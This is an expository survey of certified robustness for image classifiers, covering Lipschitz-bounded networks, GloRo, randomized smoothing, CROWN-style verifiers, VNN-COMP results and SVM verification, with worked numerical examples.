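A is antisymmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. The exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is a rotation, so the new W is orthogonal too. Suppose W = I, G has rows (−0.3, 0.5) and (−0.1, −0.2), and η = 0.1. An ordinary gradient step gives a matrix with rows (1.03, −0.05) and (0.01, 1.02), which stretches some vectors by at least 3%. In the update above, A has rows (0, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0), so the update rotates the plane by 0.03 radians without stretching anything.

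Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this method in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Matrix exponentials are slow to compute, so for small steps they keep only the first few terms of the series. In the example, keeping the terms up to A² would stretch every vector by about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate over many steps, so after each pass through the data they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

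Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind that works directly on convolution filters. LipNeXt avoids filters by shifting some of the features one position horizontally or vertically, which mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign.

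### Training for a large margin

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius for every input, but the radius is close to zero when the two largest scores are nearly equal. The radius is usually computed as the gap between those scores divided by √2, so certifying a radius ε requires a gap larger than √2ε. Ordinary cross-entropy does not require any particular gap. One remedy is to train with the hinge loss max(0, √2Lε − gap), where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and the gap is the correct class's score minus the largest other score. This loss is zero only when the network certifies the correct class at radius ε.

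GloRo, a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, builds the requirement into the classification itself. It adds an extra class that means "abstain", with the score

(largest score among the rival classes) + √2Lε.

The network certifies its prediction at radius ε exactly when the abstention score is below the top score. Suppose L = 1 and the scores are 2, 1.5 and 0.3. At ε = 0.25 the abstention score is 1.85, so the network certifies its prediction. At ε = 0.5 the abstention score is 2.21, so the network abstains.

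Training applies cross-entropy to all the classes, including the abstention class. In the example with ε = 0.25, if the first class is correct, adding the abstention class raises the loss from 0.58 to 0.98. GloRo estimates L during training instead of fixing it, so training can reduce this loss by either widening the gap or lowering L.

Margins cannot grow indefinitely. If two images from different classes are a distance d apart and the network classifies both correctly, their certified radii add up to at most d, because otherwise some point between them would have two predictions. Lai and colleagues add a statistical argument that a low Lipschitz constant limits how well a network can fit a margin requirement on a large dataset. Their logit annealing loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have large margins. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy,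 0.275 when they added a direct reward for margin, and 0.284 with logit annealing. The direct reward also spread the radii out more, which suggests that it partly enlarged margins that were already large.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect of a known Lipschitz constant with one CIFAR-10 image. In a standard ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers, the score gap is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the gap can fall by at most √2 per unit. Their 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

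### How much current networks certify

The table gives percentages for BRONet (Lai and colleagues) and LipNeXt. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The radii are ℓ2 distances of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Some of the networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
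|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
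| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

These radii are small. Within a distance of 0.14, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a level each.

On CIFAR-10, the loss of ordinary accuracy is now modest. LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, close to the 95.5% of Xing and colleagues' ordinary classifier. But certified accuracy at larger radii has improved much less. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised its ordinary accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7%, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 rose only from 54.9% to 55.8%. Among networks trained without generated images, AOL, an older and less accurate design, still does better at that radius, with a certified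 accuracy of 49.0% and an ordinary accuracy of 71.6%.

The same tension appears on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for a radius of 1. It certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, but its accuracy was 41.0%, 16 points lower than that of the LipNeXt model trained for the smaller radius.

Larger networks and more data both raise certified accuracy. On 400 of ImageNet's classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making a narrower version four times as deep, from 32 to 128 layers, raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. At that rate, reaching high certified accuracy with more data alone would require a very large training set.

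Comparing these figures with most reports of accuracy under attack would be misleading, because the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows ℓ2 distances of up to about four times the largest radius in the table. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compare certification and attacks using the same norm and radius. They trained an MNIST network with eight hidden layers using GloRo and certified 95.74% of its predictions at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. Several attacks at that radius failed to change 97.46% of the predictions, so at most 1.72% of the test images had robust predictions that were not certified. These certificates are far tighter than those for ordinary networks, but MNIST is an easy dataset. A similar network for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141 and an ordinary accuracy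 of only 57.7%.

### Functions that a bounded network can represent

A classifier with a low Lipschitz constant can be both accurate and robust. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proves that if examples from different classes are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies all of them correctly and keeps the same prediction within distance c/2 of each. The paper reports that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so a classifier with certified radii of 2.29 exists for those images. The classifier in the proof measures distances to stored examples and would probably do badly on new images, but 2.29 is much larger than the radii in the table.

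Huster and colleagues object to bounding the constant by the product of layer norms. The earlier network for |x₁| − 1 has a product of 2, although its true constant is 1. They prove that, under ℓ∞ distance, no network of linear layers and max(0, z) units can represent |x| with a smaller product. If the product is k, then along any line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in the function's slope plus the absolute slopes at the two ends add up to at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A sine wave also has a constant of 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no network with a finite k can approximate it everywhere. Keeping the product low therefore rules out some functions whose true constant is low.

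Huster and colleagues extend the limit to ℓ2 by wrongly assuming that a matrix's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ∞ norm. The column (1, 1), for example, has an ℓ2 norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The problem with |x| still arises in ℓ2, however. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) that norm-constrained networks with max(0, z) units cannot represent |x| without reducing its slope.

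Anil and colleagues' answer was a different activation function, GroupSort, which divides the hidden units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting never increases distances, and it preserves the length of the vector. It also gives |x| exactly:

x → (x, −x)/√2 → (|x|, −|x|)/√2 → |x|.

The first and last steps are linear layers with norm 1, and the middle step sorts the pair, so the product of norms is 1. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function, but Brau and colleagues caution that the proof applies to ℓ∞ and may not transfer directly to the ℓ2 networks in the table. LipNeXt takes a related approach and applies the absolute value itself to some of its features.

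Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, let a network keep max(0, z). In 2022, Meunier and colleagues proposed a type of residual layer that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every choice of weights. With one choice, it computes x + 2max(0, −x), which is |x|. In 2025, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with max(0, z) can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. The theorem covers functions with a single output, which is enough for two classes. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs.

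A better bound can also rescue the original network. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use the fact that max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The first part is linear, so the weights before and after it can combine, and possibly cancel, before anyone takes a norm. For a hidden layer W followed by a linear layer U, this gives the bound

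½‖UW‖ + ½‖U‖‖W‖.

With W = (1, −1)ᵀ and U = (1, 1), UW is zero and both norms are √2, so the bound is 1. The bound never exceeds the product of norms, and it extends to deeper networks. The limit Huster and colleagues described therefore holds for the product of norms, but not for every way of bounding a network's constant.

### Attention has no global constant

The sensitivity of attention is harder to bound. An attention layer replaces the vector at each position in a sequence with a weighted average of all the vectors, with weights that depend on dot products between them. Suppose a sequence has two numbers, a and c, and all the learned parameters are 1. The new first value is an average of a and c with weights proportional to e^(a²) and e^(ac). At a = 0, it changes with a at the rate ½ + c²/4. This rate is 25.5 when c = 10 and about 2,500 when c = 100, so no single constant bounds it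 for all inputs.

If the inputs to an attention layer are bounded, the rate at which its output can change is bounded too, but the bound can be very large. Some designs replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant even for unbounded inputs, though the constant increases with sequence length. Others use cosine similarity. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows much of its overall structure from recent image models but leaves out attention, so its scale is not evidence that transformers can be certified in the same way.

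### When a certificate is false

The certificate divides by the Lipschitz constant, so an estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large. GloRo estimates each layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. This estimate approaches the true norm from below. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration starts with M = W and repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM. After n rounds, the estimate is the 2ⁿ-th root of the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, the estimates are as follows.

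| Rounds | Power iteration, from the vector (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping power iteration at the start would inflate the certified radius by 26%. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

Tobler and colleagues also found errors in the original GloRo software. To avoid dividing by zero, it added a tiny number whenever it normalised a vector, which made the estimated norm far too small for layers with very small weights. They exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubling those of the last, which hardly changed the predictions or the true Lipschitz constant. The software then reported that the network classified 98.42% of test images correctly with a certified radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found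 adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, so most of the certificates were false. Brau and colleagues wrongly describe the attacked share as greater than the certified one.

In response, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof of its code. The certifier computes with exact fractions, and it took 17 minutes to bound the constants of the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, it certifies each prediction in about 8 milliseconds.

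Their proof assumes that the network itself computes exactly, although real networks round every result. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a network running on a computer has no Lipschitz constant. This barely matters for networks with ordinary training, where Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the standard radii.

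A malicious developer can make the problem much worse. Murray changed the biases of the MNIST network to add one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. In rounded arithmetic, the large numbers produce errors comparable in size to the scores. Accuracy was still 98.33%, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

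Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. To be certified, a prediction then needs a score gap large enough to cover both the change allowed by the constant and the rounding error. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly on every network except the CIFAR-10 one, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the loss. The evaluation covered only fully connected networks. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern that, because LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

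### Certificates for an existing classifier

Bounded networks need special layers and training from scratch, so they don't help someone who already has a trained network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes computed bounds on such a network's Lipschitz constant, L, as vacuous and proposes rejecting suspicious inputs instead. If a perturbation of size ε changes the prediction, the new top score can exceed the next highest by at most √2Lε, so rejecting every input with a gap no larger than this catches every successful attack of that size. GloRo's abstention class applies the same test.

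Zhang and colleagues have no valid L, so they estimate it near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack within the budget, but the estimate was high enough to prove the rejection for only 62 to 82% of them. At a budget of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unperturbed images. Training the network adversarially reduced this to 32.2%.

Randomized smoothing takes a different approach and gives any classifier a score with a known constant. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, and let p_k(x) be the probability that the original classifier predicts class k for the noisy input. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest p_k. Let Ψ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and define the score

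G_k(x) = Ψ⁻¹(p_k(x)).

Whatever the original classifier, this score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by r. The region where the original classifier predicts k can have any shape. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the region of initial probability p that loses the most probability is a half-space whose boundary lies directly in the path of the move. The boundary starts σΨ⁻¹(p) ahead of x, and the move brings x closer to it by r. The remaining probability is Ψ(Ψ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), so G_k falls by r/σ. For a region of any other shape, G_k falls by no more than that, and the same argument in reverse shows that it rises by at most r/σ.

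Now let A be the most likely class and B the runner-up. In the worst case, G_A falls by r/σ and G_B rises by r/σ, so the prediction stays the same as long as

r < (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. When there are two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΨ⁻¹(p_A).

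For a linear classifier, the radius is exact. Noise changes the score w·x + b by a normal amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. If the score is positive, the probability of predicting +1 is therefore

p_A = Ψ((w·x + b)/(σ‖w‖)).

Applying Ψ⁻¹ and multiplying by σ cancels σ and leaves (w·x + b)/‖w‖, the distance to the boundary. In the earlier example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), setting σ = 0.5 gives p_A = Ψ(2) ≈ 0.977 and a radius of 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before.

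For a neural network, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the user has to estimate them by classifying many noisy copies of the input. This makes the certificate probabilistic and limits its radius. Suppose there are two classes, the user classifies 1,000 copies, and the certificate may be wrong with probability 0.001. Even if all 1,000 predictions agree, the user can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.993, so the certified radius is at most 2.46σ. In the linear example with σ = 0.1, that would be 0.25 instead of 1. A larger σ raises the limit but also makes the noisy inputs harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues report that each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of network evaluations, which they consider too slow for real-time use. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one.

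Smoothing and bounded networks can work together. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) averages the network's class probabilities over the noise instead of counting its votes. A probability with Lipschitz constant L has a variance of at most σ²L² under the noise. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax has a constant of ½, so with a 1-Lipschitz network and σ = 0.25 the variance is at most 0.016, compared with 0.25 for an evenly split vote. Lower variance gives a more precise estimate from the same number of noisy copies, so sampling error reduces the certified radius by less.

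## The view that certificates should treat the classifier as a whole

People who build verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of a trained model, object to bounding φ and w separately because the perturbation that moves the features furthest is often not the one that lowers the score most. Separate bounds ignore the direction in which the features move, and this caused much of the loss in the earlier worked examples.

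For example, let φ(x) = (x₁, 5x₂) and w = (1, 0.1), and take an input with score 1. The features can move up to five times as far as the input, which happens when the attacker changes only x₂. The length of w is 1.005, so the separate bounds allow the score to fall by 5.02 per unit of distance and certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.20. But the score is x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus a constant, so the most harmful perturbation mainly changes x₁ and lowers the score by only 1.12 per unit. The true radius is therefore 0.89.

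Treating the classifier as a whole means asking directly whether

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of w·φ(x + δ) + b

is positive. The answer settles the matter for an input of class +1, but the minimum is hard to compute for most classifiers. The methods below either compute it at great cost or find a lower bound that keeps some information about direction.

### Regions where a ReLU network is linear

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, z) and is on when z is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, every layer is linear, and so is the score. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) use this to build a certificate in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*.

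Near a given input x, the score equals v·x + a for some vector v and number a. The number that enters hidden unit j is also linear, say v_j·x + a_j, and the unit switches where this is zero. The inputs with the same on-off pattern as x therefore form a region with flat sides, each belonging to one hidden unit. Running the network once on x reveals the pattern, and computing the vectors takes little extra work. Two distances follow, with ‖·‖\* as the dual norm:

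d_edge = min over j of |v_j·x + a_j| / ‖v_j‖\*, and d_decision = |v·x + a| / ‖v‖\*.

If d_decision is smaller, the nearest point with score zero lies inside the region, and d_decision is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. If d_edge is smaller, the prediction cannot change within that distance, so d_edge is a certified radius. With many classes, the second formula uses the score gap between the predicted class and each other class and takes the smallest result.

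In the earlier network that computes |x₁| − 1, the input x₁ = 3 lies in the region where x₁ is positive. The region's edge is at distance 3 and the hyperplane is at distance 2, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two, 2, which is exact. The separate bounds gave 1 or 1.41. At x₁ = 0.2, the edge is 0.2 away, so the certified radius is 0.2, although the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.8. Checking the neighbouring region as well recovers the 0.8.

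In ordinary networks the edge is usually the problem. Croce and colleagues report that normal training produces regions too small for any meaningful guarantee. They add a penalty to the training loss,

max(0, 1 − d_edge/γ₁) + max(0, 1 − d_decision/γ₂),

which pushes both the edges and the decision boundary away from each training example, up to distances γ₁ and γ₂. In the second term, d_decision counts as negative for misclassified examples. With this penalty, they could compute the exact distance to the boundary for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset. Moving only the decision boundary was not enough to give good certificates. Nor was adversarial training, which often produced networks that resisted attacks but had no useful certificate.

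### Two straight lines for each unit

A verifier can also cover many regions at once with a single linear bound. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced one such method, CROWN.

CROWN starts by finding a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the number z that enters each unit, over all perturbations in the ball. If l is at least 0, the ReLU simply outputs z. If u is at most 0, it outputs zero. A unit with l < 0 < u may switch, and CROWN encloses its output between two straight lines:

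az ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any a from 0 to 1.

With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which meets the ReLU's graph at both ends of the interval. CROWN sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the graph.

The method then works backwards from the score. To bound the score from below, it substitutes the lower line for each unit with a positive weight and the upper line for each unit with a negative weight. This gives a linear function of the layer before, whose units have new combined weights, and the same substitution applies again. At the input, the result is a vector v and a number c such that

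score(x + δ) ≥ v·(x + δ) + c for every δ in the ball.

The right-hand side is never smaller than v·x + c − ε‖v‖\*. If this bound is positive, CROWN has proved that the prediction is robust at ε. The lines depend on ε, so a binary search finds the largest radius CROWN can certify. CROWN takes the norm only at the last step, after summing the contributions from different units, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

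With many classes, it is better to apply the procedure to the difference between two scores than to each score. Bounding each score separately means comparing the correct class's lowest score with a rival's highest, although these may occur at different inputs.

For |x₁| − 1 at x₁ = 3, no unit switches as long as ε is below 3, so the linear bound equals the score, x₁ − 1, and CROWN certifies the true radius of 2. At x₁ = 0.2 the score is negative, so CROWN needs an upper bound. With ε = 0.7, x₁ ranges from −0.5 to 0.9 and both units may switch. The two upper lines add up to (0.4x₁ + 0.9)/1.4, which is at most 0.9, so the score is at most −0.1. The bound stays negative until ε reaches 0.8, the true radius.

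CROWN does less well after a small change to this network. If the bias rises from −1 to 0.5, the score |x₁| + 0.5 is positive everywhere and no perturbation can change the prediction. But at x₁ = 1, once the units can switch, CROWN's rule for a gives the lower bound x₁ + 0.5, which certifies a radius of only 1.5. An older method, Fast-Lin, always makes each unit's lower line parallel to its upper line and certifies 2. Giving both units' lower lines the same slope a would be best, since ax₁ and −ax₁ cancel and the bound is 0.5 for every ε. Minimising the area for each unit separately therefore doesn't always give the best bound for the whole network.

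The rule usually helps on larger networks. The table gives average certified radii over 100 test images for fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer. Fast-Lip is a certificate based on a local Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Norm | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ2 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ2 | 0.004 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
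| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 |

For ℓ2 perturbations, CROWN's radius is 3.5 times Fast-Lip's on MNIST and 18 times on CIFAR-10, so following the weights through the network matters more as depth grows. The radii are still tiny, with CROWN's on CIFAR-10 less than half a brightness level out of 255. Each radius also covers only one randomly chosen wrong class, so the radius against all wrong classes would be smaller. Each certificate took between 4 and 22 seconds on one processor core. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which it bounds with tangents and chords.

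### From bounds to exact answers

The main successor, α,β-CROWN, improves the bound in two ways. The α part tunes the slopes a by gradient ascent, which would find the equal slopes in the last example. The β part uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases, with a chosen unit on or off, and bounds each separately. In the same example, splitting at x₁ = 0 gives the scores x₁ + 0.5 and −x₁ + 0.5, each at least 0.5 on its own side of the split.

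Splitting enough times always gives an exact answer for a ReLU network, because the score is linear once no unit can switch. But k units that may switch can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for all other NP-complete problems, and none are known.

One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "p or not q or r". A small network can encode it. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and give this clause the hidden unit

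max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r),

which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. An attacker could cheat with values between 0 and 1. To prevent this, a second output adds up max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1) over all the variables, which is positive unless every value is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then the same as solving the 3-SAT problem. The network has only one hidden layer, so the difficulty does not depend on depth.

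*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that uses this kind of encoding to test verifiers on problems with known answers.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular network can take far less time to verify. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, could take several hours to find the exact distance for one input to a network with 300 hidden units. Verification time also depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake verify networks exactly by giving a yes-or-no variable to each unit that may switch. They examined networks from several kinds of robust training, all for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and could prove that a large fraction of the units in each never switch within the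 budget and so need no variable. Robust training can therefore make a network easier to verify as well as harder to fool, and the penalty of Croce and colleagues encourages this by pushing the edges of the regions away.

### What current verifiers achieve

Seven verifiers took part in the 2025 competition, which had 16 main benchmarks and a time limit for each problem. A verifier could prove the property or refute it with a counterexample. It earned ten points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The table lists the four highest-ranked tools and SobolBox, which came last.

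| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or unsupported | The same, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

The last column accepts counterexamples that miss by up to a millionth. The organisers added it after finding that rounding could make the same counterexample succeed on one machine and fail on another. Murray studied the same problem for Lipschitz certificates. SobolBox searches by sampling, so its "proofs" are only high-confidence guesses, which probably explains its high error count. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on the same combination of linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors.

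These counts are not certified accuracies, because they include problems from aircraft control and databases, and because the designers of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet benchmarks removed images that plain CROWN could already verify. The networks in those two benchmarks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and a verifier has 100 seconds per image. A secondary track included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel.

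The same track included two vision transformers with two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 1/255. Linear bounds can therefore handle attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant, but only in very small models so far. Lipschitz-bounded networks can be far larger because certifying an input takes no search. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026.

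### Verifying kernel machines

The same issue arises with kernel machines. The score is a sum over support vectors, and each term depends on the same perturbed input. Bounding the terms one at a time allows a different worst-case input for each term.

Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, use abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that runs a calculation on sets of values instead of single values. In the simplest version, if each pixel can vary by ε, the verifier replaces each pixel with an interval and does the classifier's arithmetic on intervals. The resulting bounds are exact for a linear classifier with two classes, because each input appears only once in the calculation. They can be much too wide when an input appears repeatedly. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although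 it is always 0.

Ranzato and Zanella address this by tracking which input each variation came from. They use affine forms, which represent a value as a centre plus a multiple of a noise variable for each input. Every noise variable lies between −1 and 1, and x − x is exactly zero. Products and exponentials leave a remainder that does not fit this form. With thousands of support vectors, giving each remainder its own variable would be too slow, so they collect all the remainders in a single error term.

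They illustrate this with an SVM that has four support vectors and the kernel (x·x′)², using the input (5, 1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 1. Intervals put the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which doesn't establish robustness because the range includes both signs. Affine forms put it between 0.13 and 3.25, so the prediction is robust. The paper gives this second range as 0.20 to 3.07, but its calculation wrongly treats the squares of the noise variables as always equal to 1. Its conclusion still holds. The lowest score that any allowed perturbation can produce is about 0.9, so the affine lower bound of 0.13 still misses most of the margin.

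A verifier can lose precision again when it compares several classes. Suppose the scores of two classes are 3 and 2 at one input and 1 and 0.5 at another. The first class scores higher at both inputs, but a verifier that keeps only each class's range, 1 to 3 and 0.5 to 2, can't rule out a higher score for the second. Ranzato and Zanella show that a similar problem affects SVMs that combine the votes of pairwise classifiers, even if the verifier handles every pair exactly.

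Their tool, SAVer, uses intervals and affine forms together and keeps the tighter result. The table shows the share of images that SAVer verified, out of those classified correctly among the first 100 MNIST test images. For comparison, it includes results on two neural networks for DeepPoly, a verifier that also uses linear bounds. Ranzato and Zanella read these results off published charts.

| Classifier, by ℓ∞ radius | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
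|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SVM, polynomial of degree 9 | 100% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Network, adversarially trained | 100% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 80% |
| Network, ordinary training | 100% | 95% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

SAVer can certify SVMs at these radii, and it needed at most half a second per image. The low figures for the ordinary network do not prove that the network is fragile, because they are only lower bounds on the share of robust images. The verified share was lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, and it fell when the SVM was trained on more examples.

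In *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) apply a method for neural networks to SVMs. They first write the SVM as a small network. For a polynomial kernel, the first layer computes the dot product of x with each support vector and adds a constant, the activation function raises each result to a power, and the output layer applies the weights α_i. A Gaussian kernel needs two hidden layers, one for squared distances and one for exponentials.

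Finding the lowest score is then a minimisation with one equation for each connection between layers. The Lagrangian dual drops these equations and adds each one's error, times an adjustable multiplier, to the quantity being minimised. For fixed multipliers, the problem splits into small problems with one variable each, which are easy to solve. The result is a valid lower bound for any multipliers, so the verifier can adjust them step by step and stop as soon as the bound is positive.

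The expression x − x shows how this recovers lost information. We replace the two occurrences of x with separate variables s and t, both between −1 and 1, and add the equations s = x and t = x. Without the equations, the minimum of s − t is −2. We then add μ(x − s) and ν(x − t) to s − t. With μ = 0.5 and ν = −0.5, the total is 0.5s − 0.5t and the minimum rises to −1. With μ = 1 and ν = −1, all the terms cancel and the minimum is 0, the exact value of x − x.

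Liu and colleagues compared their verifier, SDVer, with SAVer on the first 100 test images for four pairs of classes: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats. For linear kernels, the two verified the same share of images, as they should if both are exact. SDVer verified the same share or slightly more for polynomial kernels, and clearly more on all four pairs for Gaussian kernels. The improvement takes time because the search for multipliers may run for up to ten million steps. SDVer also handles only two classes.

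### A convex function in place of the linear head

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) offers a compromise between separate bounds and a search over the whole classifier. It keeps a feature map φ with a known Lipschitz constant L_φ but replaces the linear head with a convex function g. The classifier predicts class 1 when g(φ(x)) is positive and class 2 otherwise. To make g convex, the paper uses a ReLU network with nonnegative weights between hidden layers.

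A convex function never falls below its tangent plane at any point. Writing ∇g for the gradient of g at φ(x), this means that

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)).

The last term is at least −‖∇g‖\* L_φ ‖δ‖, so an input in class 1 keeps its prediction within the radius

g(φ(x)) / (L_φ ‖∇g‖\*).

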